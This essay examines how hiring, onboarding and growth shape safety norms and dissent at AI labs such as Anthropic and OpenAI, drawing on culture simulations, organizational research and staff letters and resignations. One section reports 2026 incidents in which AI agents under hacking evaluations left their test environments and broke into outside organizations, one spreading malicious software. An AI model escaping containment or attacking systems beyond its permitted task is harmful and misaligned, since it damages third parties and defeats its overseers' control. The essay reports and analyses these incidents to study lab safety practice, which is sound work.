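With turnover of 10 percent, the formula gives these chances for a well-matched applicant and a poorly matched one:

| Applicant's score | Company growing by 10% | Company growing by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 77% |

In the slow-growing company, the well-matched applicant is more than twice as likely to get the job, but her advantage nearly disappears in the fast-growing one because recruiters need so many people.

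With the new formula, faster growth weakened the culture. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score after 100 steps was about 2 points lower with medium growth than with low growth, and about 2 points lower still with high growth. Takahashi (髙橋) acknowledges that this follows from how the formula links growth to hiring. The settings also don't come from real companies, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

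More turnover, on the other hand, strengthened the culture, because poorly matched employees left and recruiters replaced them with people they had already begun to socialize. Raising management's efforts from low to medium added about 2 points, but raising them from medium to high added about 7. In the simulation, employees' scores fade when they go too long without meeting someone with a higher score. A little training barely offsets this, but with enough training, employees keep meeting colleagues who can raise their scores further.

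If real companies behave similarly, a lab that halves its safety onboarding during a busy quarter could lose more than half the benefit. Takahashi concludes that companies most need selective hiring and active socialization while they are growing. Recruiters and mentors are also busiest during growth.

When two employees meet in Takahashi's version, the one with the lower score may learn from the other, but the higher score never falls. In that respect it is more optimistic than Harrison and Carroll's. In a real lab, though, a persuasive new launch lead could easily convince a veteran engineer on launch night that a ten-minute time limit is close enough.

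### A worked example of a growing lab

A smaller model makes it easier to see what decides the outcome. Its figures are invented for illustration, though its share of newcomers is close to Anthropic's in September 2026. The norm is that someone who finds a faulty test keeps objecting after a launch lead dismisses the concern. The norm's level, meaning the share of people who would do this, is 0.9 among veterans and 0.6 among newcomers. At the end of each year, 60 percent of staff are newcomers.

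If newcomers learn nothing in their first year, the company's average falls from 0.9 to 0.72:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

If they close half the gap between themselves and the veterans, they reach 0.75, and the average falls only to 0.81:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.81

If newcomers the next year copy their colleagues, they learn from people whose average is 0.81. Closing half of that smaller gap takes them only to about 0.71, and the year after that, the average they copy is lower still. If the lab instead teaches every intake to a fixed standard of 0.9, newcomers reach 0.75 every year.

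| Illustrative case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers learn nothing | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Newcomers learn from the current average | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Newcomers learn from a fixed standard of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The final column shows where the average settles in each case. When newcomers learn from the current average A, next year's average is 0.7A + 0.18, which settles at 0.6. With a fixed standard, next year's average is 0.4A + 0.45, which settles at 0.75. Copying colleagues therefore only delays the decline to 0.6, the level at which people arrive. Both paths give 0.81 after one year, so a lab that checked its staff then couldn't tell which path it was on.

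Slower hiring delays the decline but doesn't change the final level. If only 30 percent of staff were new each year and they learned from the current average, the level after five years would be 0.73 instead of 0.65, but it would still be falling toward 0.6. A lab that slows its hiring has to use the extra time to improve something else. If it chose better entrants, who arrived at 0.7, the average would settle at 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the kind of learning. If it kept training its veterans, so that they too closed half of their remaining gap to the fixed standard every year, the average would settle at about 0.79.

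In a real lab, a fixed standard could be a written rule with its reasons, a record of launches the lab delayed, or a drill that is equally hard to pass every year. Management's training works similarly in Harrison and Carroll's program, since it keeps pushing scores up even when the average has fallen. Mentors are a less reliable standard because they were newcomers themselves a year earlier.

Leaders can lower a fixed standard too, as Anthropic's did when they dropped the pledge to pause. According to thezvi, one special share gives Anthropic's founders, as a group, 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Thousands of new employees or shareholders therefore can't outvote them on those matters, but the standard depends on a handful of people not changing their minds.

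The example makes assumptions that would fail in practice. A company can't remain 60 percent new for long. To do so, Anthropic would need more than 80,000 employees within three years, even if nobody left. Newcomers might also close less than half the gap when there are too few veterans to teach them. And the example treats everyone as equally influential, although a launch lead who doesn't hold the norm can overrule several engineers who do.

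People's willingness to object may also depend on how many others they expect to support them. An engineer might speak up if she thinks two-thirds of her colleagues would back her, but stay quiet if she thinks only half would. A small fall in the average could then silence many people at once, rather than gradually as in the example. A few visible objections could also make many others willing to speak.

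### What happened to founders' plans in Silicon Valley

The simulated companies follow the same rules as they grow, while the leaders of real companies usually change how they manage people. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied this in young Silicon Valley technology firms starting in 1994, and covered 167 of them according to *Commitment Counts* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

Researchers asked a founder of each firm what model they had in mind for the organization at the start, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) sorts the answers by how the firm meant to keep employees, choose them and control their work. Most fell into one of five models.

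| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What guides their work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit in | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | People with great potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for the task | The boss | 7% |
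| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |

The other 30 percent of founders had plans that didn't match any of these models.

The plans were fairly durable. In 44 percent of the firms, the chief executive described the same model as the founder on all three points. The commitment and bureaucracy models lasted best, and no firm that began with the commitment model had become a bureaucracy. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examined how founders' models shaped the later management of staff. In related work, the team found that a founder's original plan predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's plan did not. So a founder's ideas can last after the founder no longer knows everyone.

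Firms that changed the plan had higher turnover. On average, about 13 percent of a firm's staff left each year. The simplest analysis by Baron and colleagues implies that annual turnover was about 4 percentage points higher in firms that had changed one of the plan's three elements, and about 14 points higher in firms that had changed all three. (Baron and colleagues give 4 points for a change in all three, but their formula predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the effect without first adding it to the baseline.) The departures seem to have been concentrated among the longest-serving employees, and higher turnover hurt the firms' later performance.

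Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing the employment model destabilizes a young firm more than replacing its founder as chief executive with an outsider. Hsu, Baron and colleagues estimate in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that the risk of failure was three times as high for firms that changed the founder's model as for firms that kept it.

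But a firm may well change its model because it is struggling. Hannan said many such changes are made to cut costs, and founders described pressure from investors when money was short (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). Baron and colleagues also couldn't date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model in response to high turnover.

Anthropic most resembles the commitment model. It rejects candidates who don't fit its values, and its chief executive spends more than a third of his time on culture. But a lab with 5,300 people also needs procedures, such as rules about who may stop a launch and who may read an unredacted Risk Report. Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a firm grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous".

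The Stanford results can't show how dangerous this would be for a lab, because the firms were much smaller. Half of the yearly records in the turnover study come from firms with about 40 employees or fewer, and the largest firm had about 1,700. A lab can reduce the risk by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could introduce a formal sign-off for safety tests while continuing to hire people for their values, and ask its veterans to write the procedure. An engineer who has insisted on valid tests for three years may welcome a rule that supports her, but she may leave if the lab stops hiring people who share her values.

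The share sale could change a lab's approach even if its leaders don't intend it to, because pay becomes a stronger reason to stay. It may also divide veterans from newcomers. Kedrosky, the investor who estimated Anthropic's median tenure, suggested that newer employees may hold stock at much higher prices than early employees do, EconoTimes reported. If so, a delayed launch that lowered the share price could slightly reduce a veteran's wealth but wipe out most of a newcomer's gain.

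### What retention and departures can show

SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires stayed for two years. The figure covers only people hired by early 2023, when Anthropic had 85 employees, so it is based on perhaps 100 people. With a group that small, chance alone could move the result by about 8 points in either direction. Chance could therefore explain Anthropic's 2-point lead over Google DeepMind, but it is less likely to explain the 13-point lead over OpenAI.

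Those early hires also joined a company where they could know all the founders. Most of today's staff have been there for less than a year, so it is too early to know how many will stay for two years. Even if 80 percent do, the lab won't have learned much about its safety norms, because the retention rate would include an engineer who stopped reporting faults after a launch lead snapped at her and a colleague who is only waiting for his stock to vest.

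SignalFire also reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely in the case of Google DeepMind. Some may have moved because they trusted Anthropic more on safety, and if many did, the company was gaining staff who already held the norm. But others may have preferred its models or expected its stock to rise faster.

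Departures are just as hard to interpret. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products, and he joined Anthropic later that month. OpenAI disbanded the team. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also resigned, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had left.

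Some people seem to have left OpenAI because the company no longer met a safety standard they still held. People who give up a senior job over safety clearly hold the norm, so their resignations show that OpenAI failed to keep some of the people who held it most strongly, not that it had failed to teach it. Both simulations leave out such departures, because their employees leave over the culture only when they hold it weakly. In Takahashi's version, an employee with a score of 0.2 is eight times as likely to leave for that reason as one with a score of 0.6.

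A company-wide survey would barely have shown the loss. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 30 safety researchers who hold a norm with a strength of 0.95, while everyone else holds it at 0.7. If half of the researchers leave, the average falls from 0.708 to 0.704. But the company has lost 15 of the people most likely to notice a faulty test, and others who might have objected have seen them leave.

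New hires are also a poor explanation for these resignations. OpenAI was growing quickly, but Leike complained about the company's priorities, which its leaders set. Similarly, in the Stanford study, veterans were the most likely to leave after leaders changed the founder's model. That doesn't prove the same thing happened at OpenAI, where people had several disagreements at once, including the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

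Anthropic warns in its prospectus that rapid growth could undermine its culture. The warning is weak evidence that this has happened, because companies selling shares have good reason to list anything that might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

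Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that new models could develop so quickly that it may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported. This more specific warning may matter more to engineers preparing a launch. If it came true, they might have to choose between running a valid test and meeting a launch date every few weeks, even if they had only just learned the norm.

### When agents left their test environments

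In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked real organizations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. These incidents are among the few public signs of how well the labs' safety practices work under pressure.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be working in isolation.

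Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public did not learn of the mistakes for up to three months. Anadolu Agency also reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

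A wrongly configured test environment is like the ten-minute time limit in that someone makes a small mistake setting up a test and others have a chance to catch it. Perhaps nobody at the labs noticed, which would suggest a lack of skill or poor monitoring. If someone noticed and didn't report it, the norm failed. Or someone may have reported it and a manager decided to carry on. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy. More onboarding, for example, would do little if a manager ignored reports.

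The labs' responses are more encouraging. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both accepted delays despite fierce competition, as the norm requires of leaders. But OpenAI acted after an outside company had already reported the attack, so its response is weaker evidence of how it would handle a fault that only its own staff knew about.

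Neither lab has published how long the people who set up these tests had worked there, so it is unclear whether new staff were responsible for the mistakes. Even if newcomers were involved, that would be weak evidence that they were the cause, because they make up about 64 percent of Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic chose three people at random to prepare each evaluation, about 95 percent of those teams would include a newcomer, whether or not the evaluation went wrong.

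The models had also become more capable. An agent that can't break into other computers does no harm when someone leaves its test environment connected to the internet, and staff may never learn of the mistake. With a more capable agent, the same mistake can lead to a break-in. Incidents could therefore increase even if staff were as careful in 2026 as in 2023, and the habits veterans learned with weaker models might no longer be enough.

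A lab can test whether newcomers are the problem by comparing error rates, which requires counting the evaluations in which nothing went wrong. Suppose newcomers set up 240 evaluations last year and made serious mistakes in 12, while veterans set up 160 and made serious mistakes in 8. Newcomers set up 60 percent of the faulty evaluations, but both groups had an error rate of 5 percent, so retraining only newcomers would leave out the group responsible for the other 40 percent. The lab should then look at who reviewed the 20 faulty evaluations, how long each mistake lasted, and whether anyone had raised it before an agent got out.

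## Whether screening for mission narrows dissent

An engineer who reports a badly configured evaluation may agree with her lab about everything else and want a valid test so that the launch goes well. A colleague may think that nobody should be building the model at all. Both are dissenting if they openly object, but a mission screen is much more likely to keep out the colleague than the engineer.

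### Disagreement about ends and means

The colleague disagrees about ends, meaning whether the lab should exist or should be building ever more capable models, while the engineer disagrees about means, such as whether this model should ship on Thursday. People also differ in how readily they voice disagreement. Someone who doubts the whole enterprise can say nothing for years, and someone who believes in it completely can argue with her manager every week. Screening that narrows the range of views about ends could therefore leave arguments about launches unchanged, or even make them more frequent.

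Anthropic's purpose rests on the beliefs that AI could be extremely dangerous and that a careful company should build it anyway, because otherwise less careful ones will lead. Many people hold only the first. Some critics concerned with AI safety argue that Anthropic's founders sped up the AI race by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then starting a competitor. Someone who agreed might be as worried about AI as anyone at the company, but she would probably not apply, and she could struggle in an interview about commitment to the mission if she did. Anthropic could therefore end up with staff who are unusually worried about AI but rarely disagree about what to do.

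### How alike people in one organization become

Benjamin Schneider's attraction–selection–attrition theory predicts this kind of narrowing. It holds that people within an organization become more alike. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) tested the theory in *Personality and organizations* by comparing about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations, and found that managers' personalities differed between organizations. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) extended the finding to personal values and linked them to the characteristics of the organizations' top leaders.

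These results are weaker support than they appear. If managers average 60 out of 100 for sociability at one firm and 50 at another, the firms differ, but each may still employ both very unsociable and very sociable people. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) points out that the 1998 method compares organizations with each other, so it can't show directly how alike the people inside one are. The 2018 study instead used data collected at several points in time. People within organizations became more alike, to varying degrees, and selection contributed more to this than who applied or who left.

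Another test, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, examined the stage when employees stay or leave and found no support for the idea that they become more alike. Both results, like Anthropic's high retention, suggest that any narrowing of dissent is more likely to happen during interviews than through departures.

Most of this research measured personality, though, and people with similar personalities can still disagree. A lab that hires hundreds of machine-learning engineers will also get people who are alike in some ways even if it never asks candidates about its mission. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations, and found that people resembled others in their occupation as well as others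 in their organization.

### When "fit" means good company

An interview can also narrow a workforce in ways its designers didn't intend. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, 40 from each industry. She also spent nine months in the recruiting department of one such firm. More than half of the 120 said fit was the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication.

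The interviewers usually used "fit" to mean leisure interests, background and manner, and said little about values at work. One law partner wanted to know whether she could sit across a table from the candidate at two in the morning. Another interviewer, a consultant, thought fit shouldn't count at all but used it anyway because her firm required a rating.

The law partner's test would be a poor one for a lab, because the most agreeable person at two in the morning before a launch may be the one who accepts the ten-minute test. Anthropic's culture interview should be less vulnerable to this problem than the interviews Rivera studied, where interviewers had little training and expected to work with the people they chose. Personal liking may still affect it, as it did the recruiters in Cable and Judge's study.

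### What fast socialization does to new ideas

Even if a lab hired people with varied views, it could train the variety out of them. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to study what an organization loses by doing this quickly. His simulated organization has 50 members, who hold beliefs about 30 facts. It also has a set of official beliefs about those facts, which March calls the organization's code and which starts out neutral on every fact.

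At each step, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with a probability called the speed of socialization. Meanwhile, the code shifts towards the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, including where it is wrong.

March found that organizations knew more when they socialized their members slowly, and knew the most when they also quickly updated their code, or shared beliefs, from those members' beliefs. Fast socialization helps a newcomer at first, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But an organization can update its code only from people who still disagree with it.

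The rule for updating the code shows how a mistake can become permanent. When most of the better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the chance that it changes at that step is:

Chance of change = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is how readily an organization updates its code, and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. Suppose a lab's code includes the belief that ten minutes is long enough for a hacking test. Five engineers are better informed than the code, and four of them think ten minutes is too short, so k is 3. If p is 0.5, the chance of correcting the mistake is 88 percent. But if onboarding has persuaded two of those four that ten minutes is fine, three of the five agree with the code, and the mistake remains.

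New arrivals can correct some of an organization's mistakes. In March's simulation they hold random beliefs, so on average they know less than the people they replace, but some are right where the code is wrong. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the simulation, also found that a little turnover makes up for some of the harm.

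Turnover mattered most when the facts kept changing. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of reversing at every step. Without turnover, the organization's code became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than guessing. With 10 percent turnover at each step, it stayed moderately accurate. March warned that this benefit would shrink considerably if the organization chose recruits whose beliefs were already close to its code. A mission screen may select such recruits.

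The facts AI labs work with change quickly, so a safeguard that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's. More than half of Anthropic's staff joined recently enough to see the company's habits as newcomers, and that advantage would be wasted if they all arrived with the same opinions. But the simulation makes correction look easier than it is, because its code learns only from people who really are better informed, and on launch night nobody can look up whether the engineer or the launch lead is right.

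March's result does not necessarily contradict the case for teaching newcomers a fixed safety standard as early as possible, because a safety norm is about conduct and the members in his model hold beliefs about how the world works. A lab can insist from the first day that everyone reports faults and that nobody launches on an invalid test, and still take much longer to persuade newcomers that its tests are good or that its strategy is right.

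Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study of real companies found that large firms with strong cultures performed more consistently in stable industries, but that this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. He measured financial performance, so the study can't show whether strong cultures make safety mistakes more likely. It does suggest that shared beliefs help a company less when its industry keeps changing, and AI has changed faster than most industries.

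### Why committed people may object more

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the classic reason to expect mission screening to increase dissent. Members of a declining organization can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, and so more likely to complain. An engineer who loses confidence in her lab's tests can move to a rival if she joined only for the salary, but she has a reason to stay and argue if she cares about the lab.

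Hirschman also considered organizations that are hard to get into. People who sacrificed a lot to join may at first refuse to notice problems, because that would mean they had sacrificed for nothing. Once they do notice, they may fight harder than anyone to fix them. Recruits at a lab that turns away most applicants could therefore raise few objections in their first year and stronger ones later. But Hirschman thought that complaints are more effective when the person complaining could credibly leave, and an employee waiting for valuable stock to vest can't easily threaten to.

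The psychologist Dominic Packer distinguishes dissenters, who challenge a group's norms in order to change them, from people who stop caring about the group. His normative conflict model predicts that strongly committed members will dissent when they think a norm is harming the group. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) tested this in four studies. In one, people recalled past disagreements in their groups, and the strongly committed said they had spoken up for the group's sake.

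In two of the other studies, both experiments, committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. The last study measured what people actually said in what they believed was an online chat room, and the pattern was the same.

How far ahead people are thinking may also affect whether they dissent. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* reports two experiments in which researchers prompted some participants to think more abstractly, which tends to favour long-term goals. Among those participants, strongly committed members were more willing to dissent than weakly committed ones. On launch night everyone is thinking about the next morning, which may be why even devoted staff let problems pass. A launch review would do better to ask each person how the release might damage what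 the lab is trying to achieve over the next five years than to ask whether anyone has concerns.

However, loyal people don't always speak up. Packer has also found that strongly committed members hold back criticism of their group when they are thinking about a rival group, and people at AI labs are usually aware of their rivals. Research in ordinary workplaces is mixed. Some studies find that people who identify strongly with their employer are no more likely than others, or are less likely, to break its rules in order to help it.

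Groups may also misread loyal critics. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a paper on political dissent, notes that groups often treat members who break with their norms as traitors or assume they no longer care. A launch lead who decides the engineer isn't a team player because she keeps objecting would be making the same mistake, and he might lose the most committed member of his team.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that its interviews look for people who have defended unpopular beliefs. If interviewers can recognize such people, the interviews could bring in more employees who speak up. But a candidate who spent three years warning colleagues at a bank about AI catastrophe, though she showed courage, would agree with nearly everyone at Anthropic about it. The interviewer would learn more about whether she would dissent there by asking about a time when she disagreed with people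 who shared her aims.

### How the two effects could combine

A screen can thus reduce the number of people who hold an unusual view but make those who remain more likely to voice it. Whether objections become more or less likely overall depends on the size of each effect, which nobody has measured at a lab. In this invented example, six people chosen at random attend a meeting, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of them objects.

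| Hiring method and subject | Share of staff who disagree | Share of those who would say so | Chance of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, ends or means | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Screen for agreement, ends | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| Screen for agreement and outspokenness, ends | 5% | 90% | 24% |
| Screen for agreement and outspokenness, means | 20% | 90% | 70% |

With the combined screen, the lab would hear many more objections to its launches and somewhat fewer to its existence. Its leaders could truthfully say that people there argue all the time, but almost all of the arguments would be about how to do the work. The lab might need arguments about whether to do the work at all only once or twice in its history, for example when deciding whether to let AI systems take over its own research.

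### What lab staff have done in public

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, also signed, and Altman returned the same week.

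Few companies have seen so many staff defy their board. But OpenAI's employees did so together and in support of their boss, so their letter shows little about whether any of them would contradict a launch lead alone. Their choice was also close to a real version of the question Anthropic asks candidates about worthless stock. At least nine in ten employees chose to save the company, although the board, according to the letter, had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing it to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

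That choice doesn't prove that they cared more about money than safety. The board gave no specific safety reason for the dismissal, so staff had little to weigh against losing their jobs and a share sale that was about to make many of them rich. Some may have signed because everyone else had. The few dozen who didn't sign weren't necessarily on the board's side, since some may have been on holiday.

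OpenAI's exit agreements show that former employees may stay silent because a contract requires it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the departures from OpenAI's long-term safety work, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock, and the company released former employees from the promise. It is unknown how many had kept quiet because of it, but the number of public critics before May 2024 would have understated how much OpenAI's former staff disagreed with the company.

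The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

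OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees at the time, so about 0.4 percent of its staff signed, compared with more than 90 percent for the letter supporting Altman seven months earlier. Far more people may have agreed with the later letter than signed it. The four who signed wanted a right to criticize the company and evidently didn't feel safe using their names, while the staff who supported their chief executive were protected by their numbers.

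No serving Anthropic employee signed "A Right to Warn", but that does not show that Anthropic's screening had produced a more contented or more obedient staff. Anthropic had only about 600 employees then. If each had been as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee, there would still have been a 9 percent chance that none signed, and a higher chance if friends tend to sign together.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, drew many more signatures. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. If OpenAI kept to its hiring plan, it and Anthropic had roughly 10,000 staff between them that month. The signers would equal about 13 percent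 of that number, but a smaller share of all the staff who could have signed, because employees of other labs signed too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Their support suggests that the signers had raised something their employers needed to hear, but it also made signing much less risky. The letter is good evidence that many staff wanted a slower pace, but we can infer little from it about whether they would say so against their leaders' wishes.

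| Event | Who took part | Out of roughly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter supporting Altman, November 2023 | Over 700 OpenAI staff | 770 | Over 90% |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 4 serving OpenAI staff, all anonymous | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Over 1,300 staff of several labs | 10,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic alone | About 13% at most |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | 1 who left and 2 who publicly backed parts of his case | 5,000 at Anthropic | 0.06% |

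### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent case of disagreement about ends. He worked on training models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic and left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, as Mills reported. He kept his OpenAI shares. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called the shares "blood money" in front of an audience at Stanford, explaining that he liked money, and then promised in November to give their full value to AI safety organizations.

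Coxon presumably passed Anthropic's culture interview. Perhaps he already had these doubts and the interviewer missed them, or heard them and didn't mind, or perhaps he developed them after he arrived. In any case, the interview didn't screen out someone who would later say publicly that his employer was gambling with people's lives.

His comparison of the two companies is more revealing than his departure. He wrote that OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, Anthropic's staff largely share his fear but disagree with his conclusion, as one would expect when a company screens for both of the beliefs behind its mission.

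Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race might later lead people to skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify continuing. This resembles Packer's finding that committed people criticize their own group less when they are thinking about a rival. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

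Coxon's main demand, that Anthropic refuse to let AI systems build their own successors, also shows that ends and means can be hard to separate. A manager might see this as a choice of research method, but for Coxon it determines whether the company is worth working for.

Coxon urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the colleagues who publicly backed parts of his case, didn't go that far. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their posts are therefore weak evidence that an employee can say the company should stop.

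Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. If so, outsiders who read only public statements would underestimate how worried lab staff are, and may misjudge how much those staff disagree with each other.

Coxon was not the only person to leave Anthropic with a warning. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, had resigned earlier in 2026 with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril", reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon had made much the same argument. Coxon's warning stood out because it spread so far, with more than 115 million views, so attention is a bad measure of how much dissent a lab contains.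 Nolan notes that departing staff had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and largely spared Anthropic, but people may have had less to complain about at Anthropic, which was also much smaller until recently.

### Why none of these cases isolates screening

Measuring how screening affects dissent would require knowing how rejected candidates would have behaved if hired, which nobody can observe. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't help much, because the companies also differ in their leaders, pay, contracts and history. The interview results of the people who signed the letters aren't public. Coxon worked at both labs, so comparing his time at each removes some of the differences between people, but he is only one person and he left the labs at different times.

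Anthropic might learn more by comparing people who joined shortly before interviewers began asking about worthless stock with people who joined shortly after. It could survey both groups anonymously on whether Anthropic should be building frontier models, and use its records to count the faults each group reported in its first year. A difference might still be due to the stock price, which also changed in those months.

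For a fairer test, the lab could randomly select half the candidates whose culture scores are just below the pass mark, hire them for jobs with limited access, and compare them with people who scored just above it. If 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other objected to a decision in their first year, the lab would need about 95 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic hires enough people to make this feasible. However, the test would show only how the screen affects borderline candidates, and the people with the most unusual views probably fail by a wide margin or never apply.

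### Scoring candidates for the quality of their objections

A lab that wants to keep its mission screen can change what earns a high score. The interviewer could describe a real, disputed decision, such as Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, and ask for the best case against it. Candidates would score well for making a strong argument and saying what evidence would change their minds, whichever side they took. Anthropic already expects candidates to think critically about the company, so the main change would be scoring them on it.

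Candidates will soon learn to bring a safe criticism, perhaps that the company communicates too little. The lab can check for this by keeping a list of the objections that successful candidates raise. If 200 new hires criticized the pace of launches and none questioned whether the lab should be competing to build AI at all, the interview is probably still selecting for people who agree with the lab's goals. Interviewers' own opinions may also bias their ratings, because people tend to find arguments for their own side more intelligent. If the lab still employs someone who opposes the decision under discussion, having that person and a supporter both rate the transcript would reduce this bias.

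### Hiring sceptics

The lab could also deliberately hire people who doubt its strategy, while still screening them for conduct. Someone who thinks the lab should slow down can report faults as faithfully as anyone. A candidate who thinks the danger is imaginary, however, may see no point in spending two days rerunning an invalid test. The lab should ask both candidates what they did the last time a test was invalid.

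A lab needs fewer sceptics if it assigns them to groups deliberately. About 21 percent of all staff would have to be sceptics for a random group of six to have a 75 percent chance of including at least one. But if only 5 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 people were sceptics, there would still be 265 of them, enough to put one on every important launch review.

March's simulation suggests that sceptics will need protection. Among organizations with the same average speed of socialization, those with a mix of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than those where everyone learned at the same rate. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefited more from it until everyone converged, so nobody has a personal incentive to learn slowly. A manager who prefers enthusiasm may not promote an employee who keeps doubting the strategy, so the lab should check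 each year whether its sceptics are getting smaller raises than similar colleagues.

Many of the best critics will refuse to work at a lab whose existence they oppose, and others will leave as Coxon did. A lab can get some of the benefit of having such critics by asking ordinary new hires for their criticisms early. In her first week, before hearing the chief executive speak, each new hire could write half a page on what she thinks the lab gets wrong. At about 330 hires a month, one person could read them all in two or three days. If a new hire is right, the lab should change its practice quickly, since March's organizations learned most when the code changed quickly and members were slow to adopt it. The lab could ask her again a year later. If everyone's answers have become the same, onboarding has changed their opinions as well as their conduct.

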